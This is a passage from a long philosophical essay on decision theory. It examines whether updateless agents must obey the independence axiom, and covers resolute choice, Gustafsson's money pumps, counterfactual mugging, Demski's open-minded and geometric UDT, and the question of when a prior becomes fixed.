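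This saves the axiom, but the axiom then rules out almost nothing. Independence requires an agent that prefers *A* to *B* to also prefer a *p* chance of *A* to the same chance of *B*, other things equal. If *A* includes the chances that led to it, changing those chances turns it into a different outcome, so the agent can reverse its ranking without breaking the axiom. The axiom also requires the agent to rank lotteries that cannot exist, such as one that is certain to give "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California". *On The Independence Axiom* raises a similar objection to enriching outcomes in general.

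For an agent that only ever uses one prior, we could keep the simpler description, in which the chance of California is always 80% and "Atlanta, no offer" has a higher utility than "Boston, no offer". But we would have chosen those utilities to fit a decision the couple had already made, so the utilities would not have helped them make it.

Fallenstein would not include the chance in the outcome. On her view, the fact that a parent gave each child a 50% chance of getting the car can be a feature of the world, but a child's having had that chance cannot. The couple may therefore care about how confident they were of moving to California, but if they care about the chance itself, she thinks they are pursuing something that does not exist. Garrabrant thinks fairness between Alice and Bob does cover what happens in other possible worlds. An updateless agent that pays Omega already acts for the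 sake of a world it knows is not the actual one, so it cannot easily dismiss the couple's concern. But the couple violates independence, and an agent can pay Omega without doing so.

Richer descriptions also give the agent more to rank. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that the axioms are less convincing when a theorist has constructed the states to make the theory fit. Ellsberg's urn has three colours, which allow eight bets, and a person can easily imagine and rank all eight. Another of his experiments has two urns, each with balls of two colours, and the person can bet on either colour from either urn. Savage's theory requires a state for each pair of draws and a ranking of 16 bets, although only four are on offer. One of the 16 pays if the two balls differ in colour, which the person will never find out because they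 draw from only one urn.

This problem is worse for policies. Suppose an agent has four policies, and each could turn out well or badly. There are 16 states that specify how all four would turn out, and 65,536 ways to assign a good or bad result to those states. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank all 65,536, although only four of them correspond to policies it can follow.

Gilboa and colleagues regard consistency as one part of rationality, so they do not conclude that people should ignore the axioms. But they regard having evidence for one's beliefs as another part, and they think that sometimes no choice fully satisfies both. A US president deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons should not invent a 90% probability and act on it just to be consistent. An updateless agent has a similar problem with its prior, which has to cover everything it cares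 about before any evidence arrives.

### Replies about the couple

Some of Garrabrant's critics accept that Alice and Bob violate independence, but say that a group with real preferences would not. They cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

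Let *w* be Alice's weight and 1 − *w* be Bob's. When there are only two cities, the couple prefers Boston if

0.2*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) > *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*),

which holds when *w* is below 5/13. An 80% chance of California adds the same amount to both sides and multiplies the rest by 0.2, so Boston is still better exactly when *w* is below 5/13. No fixed weight makes the couple prefer Boston in the first case and Atlanta in the second.

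But Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group maximises expected utility, so it cannot establish that Alice and Bob should. Suppose we require only that they never choose an option when another option, or a mixture of options, is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Wald's argument then applies, with people in place of states. *Complete Class* uses arguments of this kind to defend utilitarianism. Each of the couple's choices is best for some weights on their utilities, but Alice's weight is below 5/13 when there are only two cities and above it when California is likely.

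A group may even want to randomise. In an older example from Wei Dai, one AI system wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes what it wants, so at most one can succeed. If they merged into one system that maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a merged system that tossed a coin to choose the goal. Dai took this to mean that two rational systems could agree to become one that is irrational under standard decision theory. But they could also toss the coin first and then build a system that maximises the winner's utility, which would not need to prefer randomising.

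Side payments are a better reply to the example of the couple than Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob can compensate each other, and that giving one of them a unit of utility always takes one unit from the other. Atlanta gives them a total of 1.1 and Boston gives them 0.8, so they should choose Atlanta whether or not California is possible, and Alice should compensate Bob. If a unit of Alice's utility trades for only half a unit of Bob's, Boston is better in both cases. At any fixed exchange rate, the possibility of California affects how much they should compensate each other, but not which city they should choose.

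Garrabrant agrees that a couple who could make such payments should maximise the sum, so his example depends on the decision being too large for one partner to compensate the other. A person with competing desires can often compromise too, by spending a little less on one and a little more on the other. The couple's reasons for violating independence are therefore strongest for big, one-off choices, which Armstrong's argument does not cover.

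### Uncertainty about mathematics

These arguments mostly assume that the agent knows what each policy would produce in each possible world. Wei Dai's agent often doesn't know this, because its possible worlds are programs, and it may know a program's code without being able to work out what the program will do. It therefore has to weigh possible answers to mathematical questions as well as possible worlds.

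For this problem, Dai adopted expected utility only as a "temporary placeholder". *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, quotes this remark near the start.

Suppose an agent has credence ½ that the trillionth digit of π is even. Only one answer is true, so the agent can never collect the prizes for both, just as it cannot collect on both heads and tails in a coin toss. The agent still has a reason to avoid dominated policies. Wald's theorem is harder to apply, because one of the two states is mathematically impossible and the agent may not be able to say what its policies would earn in that state. Armstrong's argument helps only if the agent faces many unrelated questions, since a thousand bets on the same digit amount to one large bet.

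## Can an agent keep to its policy without acting against its preferences?

An updateless agent that violates independence avoids Gustafsson's money pump by refusing, after its ticket has won, to exchange *B* (a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million) for *A* (a sure $1 million). Defenders of independence and those who reject it disagree first about whether this refusal is rational.

Resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who set it out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he questioned two premises of the usual arguments, separability and plan reduction. Plan reduction requires an agent to value a plan exactly as it values the lottery the plan leads to. A resolute agent can accept plan reduction and give up separability.

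### A mother with one treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, used a story about a mother with one treat and two children to defend agents that violate independence. Like Fallenstein's parent with the old car, she does not mind which child gets the treat but would rather toss a coin than choose. This preference violates independence unless the toss counts as part of the outcome.

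Suppose the daughter wins the toss and the son asks for another. If the mother considers only what can still happen, she will toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child. She will face the same choice after every toss, so she will never give the treat away. A resolute mother keeps to her plan to follow the first toss and gives the treat to her daughter.

On Machina's account, she does not have to suppress a wish to toss again. He derives an agent's later preferences from its earlier ones by keeping the risk it has already borne in the calculation. Suppose the agent had a probability *p* of reaching this choice and would otherwise have received *C*. If *V* scores whole lotteries, the agent now prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when

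V(*p* chance of *X*, otherwise *C*) > V(*p* chance of *Y*, otherwise *C*).

For the mother, *p* is ½ and *C* is her son getting the treat. If she gives it to her daughter, each child has had an even chance. Tossing again would lower her daughter's overall chance to ¼ and raise her son's to ¾, which she likes less. In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker proposes an updating method that follows McClennen and Machina and keeps such agents to their plans.

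Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use the same fractions to explain why a second toss would be unfair. They also consider a harder case, in which an official can either give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others and give the winner slightly less of it. She tosses the coin because she wants to spread the chances. Once it has landed, she could do more good by abandoning her plan and giving the full amount to the person who was not in the draw. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that she should still give the good to the winner, because having a chance benefited both people in the draw, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away.

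### Gustafsson's dilemma

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Elliott Thornley states the main objection as a dilemma. If the agent still prefers *A* when it refuses it, it acts against its own preference, which seems irrational. If it no longer prefers *A*, its preferences have changed, and the change does not defend its original preferences.

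Gustafsson takes outcomes to describe everything the agent cares about, including any wish to keep to its plans. So if the agent prefers to swap, all things considered, it has no reason to refuse. A defender of keeping to the plan might say that the plan still serves the agent's ends, since following it is better than what the agent would have had without a plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at the start, but that the alternative to following the plan is now *A*, which the agent prefers.

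An agent that comes to prefer *B* avoids the pump only by abandoning its original preferences, and Gustafsson thinks this supports the argument against them. He adds that the ability to change one's preferences is an extra option, which his decision trees do not contain. If we include it, we can also give it a cost. If changing its preferences would cost the agent two cents and the exploiter charges one cent to go away, the agent will pay the exploiter. Gustafsson makes the same reply about an agent that makes itself unable to accept later offers.

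The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, so that it prefers "*B*, as planned" to "*A*, against the plan". Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the agent's reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and having once decided to do something is not by itself a reason to do it.

The dilemma does not arise when an agent has no preference between keeping to its plan and departing from it. For example, the agent that cannot compare an apple with an orange can plan never to accept a worse apple than one it has already given up, and it can keep to that plan without acting against any preference. Gustafsson objects that departing from the plan would not be irrational either. That is relevant to his question, which is whether the agent's preferences allow a bad sequence of choices, but it does not show that keeping to the plan is a mistake.

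### A preference that never changed

*On The Independence Axiom* replies to Thornley that the dilemma misdescribes the agent. On this view, the agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, and it prefers the same act at every point, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. The reply was about an agent that maximises the growth of its wealth, but it fits an updateless agent better.

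An updateless agent with a winning ticket can keep to its policy without acting against its preferences. It compares an 11% chance of *A* with an 11% chance of *B*, as it did before the draw, and still prefers the chance of *B*. It also prefers *A* for certain to *B* for certain, but that preference is about a situation with no losing tickets. Ulysses, by contrast, had himself tied to the mast because he knew that he would want to steer towards the sirens.

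So the dilemma depends on which preference applies once the ticket has won. Gustafsson assumes separability, so he takes the preference for *A* over *B* to apply. The dilemma does not arise for an agent that rejects separability, although the agent still needs a reason for rejecting it.

However, saying that the agent prefers its policy could explain nothing. If "prefers" means only that the agent is disposed to follow the policy, then "it keeps *B* because it prefers the policy of keeping *B*" just repeats that it keeps *B*. We could describe any behaviour this way, including the professor's three payments for the contract she already had.

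The explanation has more content if we can predict what the agent will do in a staged problem from its preferences between simple lotteries. Suppose an agent follows Buchak's rule but gives a chance *p* the weight *p*/(2 − *p*) instead of *p*². Its utility is 0 for getting nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million.

| | Score with *A* | Score with *B* |
|---|---|---|
| For certain | 1 | 0.958 |
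| With an 11% chance, otherwise nothing | 0.0582 | 0.0605 |

This agent has the preferences that the staged pump exploits. Its rule predicts that it will keep *B* in the staged problem, but that it would take *A* if its chance of reaching the same choice had been 90%. The switch comes when that chance is two-thirds. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, so the agent's ranking of policies explains its later act and does not simply restate it.

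But explaining the agent's behavior does not justify it. Two such agents could each hold a winning ticket and face the same options, yet one would keep *B* and the other would take *A*, only because the first had been less likely to win. A critic can fairly ask why their earlier chances of winning should matter now.

The mother has an answer. The earlier chances matter to her because she wants to treat her children equally, and a second toss would make their overall chances unequal. She cares about her children and not about plans for their own sake, so Gustafsson's objection to valuing a plan as such does not apply to her. Bradley and Stefánsson note that if we count the chances she gave each child as part of the outcome, she even satisfies separability, at least formally. (Fallenstein would object that having had a chance is not a feature of the world.)

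### Whether risk aversion can justify keeping to the plan

Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend their defence of resoluteness to the Allais agent. If it dislikes risk or fears regret, it can avoid both by taking the sure million after its ticket has won, since the losing tickets do not make that million any less certain. Bradley and Stefánsson think such an agent should plan from the start to take *A* in the staged problem, even though it prefers an 11% chance of *B* when it must choose before the draw.

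This means giving up plan reduction, because the agent values the same final chances differently depending on when it learns that its ticket has won. It would rather choose after the draw than before, so it has no reason to pay the exploiter to withdraw the later offer. Bradley and Stefánsson thus protect the Allais agent from exploitation without requiring it to be resolute. But an updateless agent that ranks policies only by the chances they give to final outcomes cannot use this defence, since the order in which it learns things does not affect those chances.

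They recommend the same for people with Ellsberg's preferences. Before anyone draws a ball from his urn, the chance of red is exactly one-third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. If the person then learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red could be anything from one-third to one, depending on how many of the other balls are black. Red no longer has the known chance that made it attractive. Bradley and Stefánsson think that a person who kept to the original plan would be refusing to take this change into account.

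Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the apparent conflict with preferences like Ellsberg's. A person who will learn something before betting is in a different position from one who must bet immediately, so we should not expect them to choose alike. An updateless agent can answer that it does take the information into account, because its policy specifies an action for each thing it might learn. This answers the charge that it ignores information, but it does not explain why someone who prefers known chances should judge a bet by chances that no longer hold.

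The case for resolute choice therefore depends on why the agent violates independence. Fairness between people gives a reason to care about chances that are now past. Risk aversion may give one too, if the agent cares about its risk across the whole policy. But many people who want the sure million want security in the situation they are actually in, and keeping *B* would not give them that.

### Money left on the table

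A critic in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom* argues that whenever an agent violates separability, it makes a choice that satisfies its preferences less well than another choice open to it. The critic considers this essentially the same fault that makes money pumps bad, and concludes that it makes no sense to insist on avoiding money pumps while giving up separability.

The two faults look different when we compare results ticket by ticket. An agent that pays Gustafsson's exploiter to leave is a penny worse off on each of the 100 tickets than if it had turned down both offers. An agent that keeps *B* with a winning ticket is $4 million better off on ten of the eleven winning tickets than if it had taken *A*, and $1 million worse off on the other. The second agent is not certain to lose money. Keeping *B* counts as a loss only if we apply the agent's preference for *A* over *B*,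 and it is disputed whether that preference applies once the ticket has won.

Counterfactual mugging fits the critic's description better. After tails, someone who pays Omega is $100 poorer and will get nothing back. *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?*, a LessWrong comment, says that paying then is not "winning", because the coin has landed and no gain is possible. The commenter would still bind an AI to pay if they could choose before the toss, but notes that this would be a gamble, not a guaranteed win.

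The agent really does lose $100 if the coin lands tails, but the same policy brings it $10,000 if the coin lands heads. The loss is uncompensated only if we discard the heads branch. Critics who say the agent has done badly overall are therefore judging it from a standpoint that an updateless agent refuses to take.

### Garrabrant's conditional

Garrabrant thinks that the usual style of argument for independence also leads to updating, which makes an agent reflectively unstable.

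1. The usual arguments need the agent to choose, at each point, as if the remaining options were all it had ever had.
2. If Omega's coin has landed tails, the remaining options are to keep $100 or give it away, so the agent keeps it.
3. Before the toss, the same agent would rather be one that pays.
4. If it could change how it will choose, it would. It does not endorse its own way of choosing, so it is not reflectively stable.

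An agent that updates by conditioning can still fail to carry out its plans. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz lists conditions under which one might expect planning and acting to agree: the agent's basic desires stay the same, it updates by conditioning, and it knows that it does so and that it will choose rationally. An agent that meets Omega can satisfy all of these conditions, and it would still plan to pay and then refuse.

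The instability can cost the agent money. Suppose that before the toss, and before Omega has examined the agent, someone offers it a contract for $1,000 that forces it to pay Omega on tails. The agent knows it would otherwise refuse to pay, so it buys the contract, because doing so raises its expected value from $0 to $3,950. But however the coin lands, it ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had turned down the contract and had a policy of paying Omega on tails anyway.

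Gustafsson can say that this is not one of his money pumps. His principle applies when refusing every offer from the exploiter would have been enough for the agent to keep something, but here the agent must also pay Omega. In his decision trees, the agent also does not control the chance branches, whereas Omega's reward on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

Still, the two cases are uncomfortably similar. Gustafsson blames the Allais preferences because they are the reason the agent cannot trust itself to keep *B* for free. The agent that buys the contract cannot trust itself either, even though it wants only to maximise its expected dollars. If its preferences are sound, the fault must lie in how it chooses. A resolute agent would likewise say that the Allais preferences are sound and that the fault lies in how the agent chooses.

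Garrabrant admits that giving up updating makes decision theory messy and confusing, especially when the uncertainty is about logic. He thinks systems that can inspect and modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable. He grants that this may not happen, but says the arguments that such systems will acquire utility functions also suggest they will stop updating.

However, reflective stability is not a complete test of rationality. An agent could endorse its own way of choosing because its standards are bad. A person could also accept the instability and say that Omega makes irrationality useful, just as blackmailers make spite useful. Garrabrant's conditional is strongest for someone who wants an ideal agent to endorse how it chooses and also accepts a money-pump argument for independence.

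### Paying Omega without giving up independence

Someone who pays Omega cannot consistently use Gustafsson's dilemma against agents that violate independence. The payer hands over $100 knowing that it will bring them nothing. According to the dilemma, either they are acting against a preference to keep the money, or their preferences have changed since before the toss. If they reply that they have always preferred the policy of paying, an agent that keeps *B* can give the same reply.

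They can still satisfy independence in how they rank policies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Omega never turns up and nothing happens, whichever policy they have. The policy of paying is then worth $495 more than the policy of refusing, down from $4,950 more. An expected-dollar maximiser prefers paying in both cases, as independence requires.

They can also reply that the two cases differ, because what they do on tails affects what they receive on heads, while nothing the Allais agent does with a winning ticket affects what it would have received with a losing one. They might therefore adopt a weaker form of separability, on which an agent may ignore a branch only if its choice makes no difference there. This principle allows them to pay Omega, and it also supports Hammond's derivation, because the alternative prize *C* is the same whatever the agent does. Someone who accepts the weaker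 principle can argue for independence without accepting updating, so Garrabrant's conditional does not cover every argument of this kind.

But the weaker principle needs a defence too. Dai's agent ignores worlds its choice cannot affect, since they add the same amount to every policy's score. That is true if the agent adds up a separate value for each world. For Buchak's agent, the losing tickets change how much a given chance of winning is worth, even though its choice cannot change what those tickets pay. Under the principle, Machina's mother should also toss again, unless we count the fairness of the first toss as part of the outcome. Someone who pays Omega and wants to defend independence must therefore explain why values should add up across worlds, and accusing the other agent of acting against its preferences does not explain that.

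## Is there only one decision to make?

Expected utility theory links an agent's choices from different menus. Suppose an agent takes $40 over an even chance of $100. With the utility of nothing set at 0, this choice fits every utility function on which $40 is worth at least half as much as $100. It also fits Buchak's rule and the rule of comparing worst results. We need further choices to begin to tell which rule or utility function the agent uses. For example, if the agent maximises expected utility, it must also like a 20% chance of $40 at least as much as a 10% chance of $100.

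According to Nesov, an agent that picks one policy for its whole existence never makes another choice for that one to be coherent with. This holds only if the agent can decide at a single moment how to handle every problem it will ever meet, using a prior that is already complete.

Even a single choice can conflict with expected utility. Machina's mother would make such a choice if she paid a penny to toss a coin for the treat, unless the toss counts as part of the outcome. But such cases are rare. When an agent picks one policy from a finite list, its choice maximises expected utility for some utility function that assigns more utility to larger prizes, unless a random mixture of the policies does better. A mixture does better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching at least one. The proof is the same as for Wald's theorem, with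 levels of prize in place of states.

### One menu for everything

Suppose an agent may face a choice between $100 for sure and a 70% chance of $200. If it doesn't face this choice, it will receive some fixed sum. The agent follows Buchak's rule, squaring the chances, and values each extra dollar equally.

| Chance of meeting the menu | Sum it receives otherwise | Score with the sure $100 | Score with the gamble |
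|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 100 | 98 |
| 50% | $100 | 100 | 84.5 |
| 50% | $200 | 125 | 144.5 |
| 99% | $200 | 100.01 | 98.84 |

The agent takes the gamble only in the third row, where the gamble raises its overall chance of $200 from 50% to 85%. This outweighs the added 15% chance of nothing. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice in all four rows, because the fixed sum adds the same amount to both scores.

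Four such agents would choose differently from the same menu, although they all rank whole lotteries identically. To predict their choices, an observer would need to know what other problems each agent had thought it might face. If an agent maximises expected utility and the problems don't affect each other, each act in its policy is one it would also choose if that problem were certain to arise. An observer could therefore learn what the agent prefers on hundreds of menus from a single policy. Without the independence axiom, the observer would learn only that the agent ranked no other available policy higher.

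However, some coherence returns when each problem is unlikely. Suppose the agent is almost certain to receive $200, and the menu is one of many problems that it has a small chance of meeting. Moving 0.1% of probability from nothing to $100 adds about 0.2 to its score, and moving it from $100 to $200 adds about another 0.2. In every unlikely problem, the agent therefore acts like an expected utility maximiser for whom $200 is worth twice as much as $100, and it takes the gamble. If it were almost certain to receive $100 instead, the second hundred dollars would add next to nothing, and it would take the sure $100. (Economists call this a local utility function.)

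Alice and Bob would behave similarly. If they plan to fall back on Atlanta, Alice expects 0.36 and Bob expects 0.82. Under the rule of multiplying their expectations, a small gain for Alice then counts about 2.3 times (0.82/0.36) as much as an equal gain for Bob. They would use this rate in every unlikely problem.

An agent can violate independence across its whole policy and still make small choices that all fit one utility function. That function depends on the agent's other prospects, whereas expected utility theory usually treats utility as independent of them. The result also holds only if the agent's ranking changes smoothly with the probabilities. This condition fails for an agent that ranks policies by their worst possible result, because even a tiny chance of a worse result lowers the policy's score to the value of that result.

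### When does the prior become fixed?

An updateless agent needs a date from which it stops updating, and researchers disagree about what that date should be. The LessWrong essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes the strongest view, on which the agent should keep every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible point, even before it existed. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) The agent goes back this far because others may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. But an agent that reasons from before its own creation can know only what pure reasoning could establish, and the essay warns that this could greatly magnify any faults in its prior.

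One could choose a later date, when the agent knows the basic facts about its universe. According to the essay, the agent could not make all its commitments then, because no real agent can think through every useful commitment at once. It must make some of them retroactively.

Suppose an agent conditions on what it learns until some date, then stops updating for good. If Omega tosses its coin on Monday and the coin lands tails, whether the agent pays Omega can depend on that date.

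| When the agent stops updating | Weight on heads | Value of paying Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the toss | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| Tuesday, after a fairly reliable witness reports tails | 0.05 | $405 |
| Wednesday, after a better witness reports tails | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| Thursday, after Omega announces the result | 0 | −$100 |

None of these agents changes its prior after it stops updating, yet the first two pay and the last two refuse. A person who becomes updateless today keeps everything they have learned, so they have no reason to pay if they already know how the coin landed.

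An early date also calls for a broad prior, since the agent must allow for many kinds of world. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone who follows the same policy as an agent that updates. Suppose the reward is $1 million. An updateless agent will then refuse to pay Omega on Earth if its prior gives Lizard World more than about a 0.5% chance. An agent that updates rules out Lizard World as soon as it sees that it is on Earth, but the updateless agent keeps following the policy that Lizard World rewards.

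One reader replied that other worlds might punish what the lizards reward, so the effects cancel. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. He expects many of the agent's acts to depend more on imaginary alternatives than on what it knows about the world it is in, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, the date when it fixes its prior matters only if what it does in one world affects its payoff in another. Otherwise, its best policy is to act as it would after conditioning. For an agent that violates independence, the date can matter even when there are no predictors or lizards. The agent in the third row of the menu example will take the gamble if it fixes its prior while it still thinks it may receive $200, but it will take the sure $100 if it first learns that it will meet the menu.

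A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* is open to dropping independence but dislikes resolute choice because it requires a special "time of strategy fixing". Such a time is easy to specify in a toy problem, which starts when the game starts, but hard to find in a real life. The commenter adds that the particular things people want when they violate independence often don't have this problem.

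Fairness is sometimes a reason to count from a particular date. Machina's mother can count from just before the toss, when neither child had a better claim to the treat. Alice and Bob might count from their wedding, though a critic could ask why the prospects they had before they met should not count too. But disliking risk is no reason to favour one date over another, and a forty-year-old deciding how to invest would get different answers by counting risks from this morning, from graduation or from birth. This arbitrariness gives an updateless agent some reason to obey independence, a reason that does not assume separability.

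### Problems nobody foresaw

The person in Nesov's original story had never heard of Omega's game, so they had no policy for it. They must work out what they would have chosen if they had considered it earlier, which is harder than remembering a plan. They never assigned probabilities to meeting Omega or rivals such as No-mega, which rewards people who refuse, so they must also work out what those probabilities would have been.

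They also have to estimate these numbers after Omega has appeared. Seeing Omega makes similar beings seem more likely, and they must keep this from affecting their estimate of what they would have thought before, with no record of their earlier beliefs to check it against. With the earlier figures, paying is better only if the chance of No-mega was below about 33%, so two honest people could reconstruct their priors differently and disagree about whether to pay.

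*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry on LessWrong, describes a family of proposals that let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a third contributor proposed the first version in 2023. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explains that their agent could revise its prior when it became aware of a new possibility or thought further about how to choose a prior. This lets the agent consider Omega, but doesn't settle how much weight to give it. People often become aware of a possibility because it has just happened, which makes it hard to separate revising a prior to include the possibility from updating on evidence.

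Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, offers another way to deal with unforeseen problems. He studies decision trees that grow in ways nobody could have modelled, and doubts that anyone can describe a single space of states large enough to hold every model an agent might come to use. His agent instead cuts off the branches it can't analyse and assigns each one an estimated numerical value, much as a chess program evaluates a position several moves ahead. Hammond argues that the agent can still maximise expected utility in the tree that remains.

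Hammond's agent needs no special starting date, because Hammond treats each choice as the start of its own tree and ignores earlier plans. This assumes separability, which an updateless agent rejects. An agent that violates independence also can't always summarise a missing branch with one number. The agent in the menu example scores the 70% chance of $200 on its own at 98, yet in the third row it prefers that gamble to a sure $100. To evaluate a gamble like this, it would need to know every prize in the missing branch and its probability. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility can use Hammond's numbers, unless what it does in one branch affects the payoffs in another.

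### Facts the agent works out

An agent can learn a mathematical fact by thinking, so a prior from before it learned anything would have to exclude mathematics too. Suppose Omega says that it would have given you $10,000 if 7 × 8 had been 54, provided that you would pay $100 on finding that it is 56. A prior from before you could multiply might give 54 a 10% chance, which makes paying worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100, or $910. But you had to multiply to get that figure, and an agent that knew no mathematics could not compare policies. Its prior must therefore include some results of computation, and it is unclear how many.

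*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that if the agent also keeps its early credences about mathematics, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* also finds it confusing what the "real prior" would be in such cases, and distinguishes commitments that are definitely an improvement from those that are an uncertain gamble. By the same test, paying in the one-sided version of Omega's game requires an agreed prior, but always paying in the two-sided version does not, because it brings $9,900 on either result.

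*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes the problem more vivid by having Omega return every week. Each time, it asks for $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. If the agent can afford the payments and values each dollar equally, the calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski then replaces the coin with a digit of π and asks whether the other value still seems like a real possibility after years of paying. One reader would pay for single coin tosses but leaned towards never paying for the digit, because a universe with a different π might not be consistent.

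Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent uses the prior it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier date, and that date moves forward without limit. For instance, an agent that lags two years behind would pay Omega $10,400 over 104 weeks and then stop. Judged before the toss, this policy is worth 104 × $4,950, or $514,800, which is less than the value of paying forever. The agent would therefore have wanted to bind itself to keep paying. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires the condition.

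Another commenter would keep a fixed prior for physical facts but let the agent learn mathematical ones. The commenter believes, but has not proved, that a formal version of this implies something like Eventual Learning. On any such view, the agent chooses repeatedly as its mathematical knowledge grows, so its choices at different times can conflict. Nesov assumed they could not.

### Two incomplete theories

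Nesov doesn't think his argument refutes expected utility. He finds it natural for an agent's actions to express some consistent preference, even if that preference doesn't take the form of expected utility. Updatelessness doesn't include this idea. It connects the agent's actions only by making them parts of one decision, and individually they can look senseless, as when someone hands Omega $100 after tails. Expected utility does include the idea, but its usual defence has the agent update without good reason. Nesov concludes that neither theory can be used to refute the other while both are incomplete, and that expected utility is "no more a mistake than updatelessness".

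This is a fair reply to Garrabrant, who called expected utility maximisation a mistake. If an agent that decides only once can't be incoherent, avoiding incoherence doesn't count in its favour.

A theory of coherence for updateless agents would have to specify which choices must fit together, perhaps those that one decision rule would make from different priors and menus. Whether those choices fit together matters in practice to anyone who builds many agents with the same rule, even if each agent decides only once. The theory would also have to explain why they should fit together, without requiring the agent to ignore the worlds it has ruled out. It would need to specify whether an ordinary choice may depend on the starting date, and which discoveries may change the prior.

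*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) offers part of such a theory. Its example is a machine that must learn whether people value puppies or rainbows. The machine gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and will find out which is true soon after someone switches it on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that, whichever they value, people care as much about what the machine would have made in the other possible world as about what it makes in their own.

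| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine that maximises expected utility always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. Demski instead has the two hypotheses bargain. If they can't agree, the machine does what an agent that updates would do, which here means making what people value. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest product of gains over that fallback under the two hypotheses. A reader points out that the rule must exclude policies that are worse than the fallback under both hypotheses, since two losses multiply to a positive number. In this example, any gain under one hypothesis is a loss under the other, so the machine keeps to the fallback.

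Demski notes that the result still maximises expected utility, but for a "fair" prior instead of the machine's honest one. The fair prior here gives rainbows a weight *w* such that a small shift between rainbows and puppies leaves expected utility unchanged. This requires 100*w* = 90(1 − *w*), so *w* is 9/19, or about 0.47. All three policies tie at this weight, so the fair prior allows the machine's choice but doesn't determine it. The weight also depends on the menu. If puppies were so hard to make that a universe full of them was worth only 50, the weight on rainbows would fall to 1/3. Under the proposal, then, the choice from each menu maximises expected utility for some prior, but that prior can differ between menus.

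A critic of the proposal argued that if people care equally about both worlds, the machine should make only rainbows, because they take fewer resources. Demski replied that people have true values, even if they don't know what they are, and that his rule protects those values whichever hypothesis is right. The critic's argument is sound if the aim is to maximise expected value under the honest prior, but Demski also wants a guarantee, which expected utility alone doesn't provide. He admits that the rule fails when two hypotheses want exactly opposite things. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is zero at best and gives the machine no reason to make improvements that would help everyone else.

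*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies a different kind of coherence, between an agent and the later agents it becomes or builds. It looks for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches results for expected utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory. Because these results assume expected utility maximisation, they can't show that an updateless agent has to maximise expected utility. They also need assumptions about how decisions at different times relate. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay had pointed out that a programmer's choice to build a machine that will take some act may not be linked to the same facts as the machine's own choice to take it a thousand years later.

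Demski may be moving further from expected utility. According to a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he was open to giving up both independence and continuity in a private conversation in August 2025. He would start instead from something like infra-Bayesianism, which judges a policy by its lowest expected value over a set of priors, as the agent with Ellsberg's preferences did. That agent's choices also depend on its starting date, since it keeps its original bets on the urn only if it fixes its priors before the coin toss.
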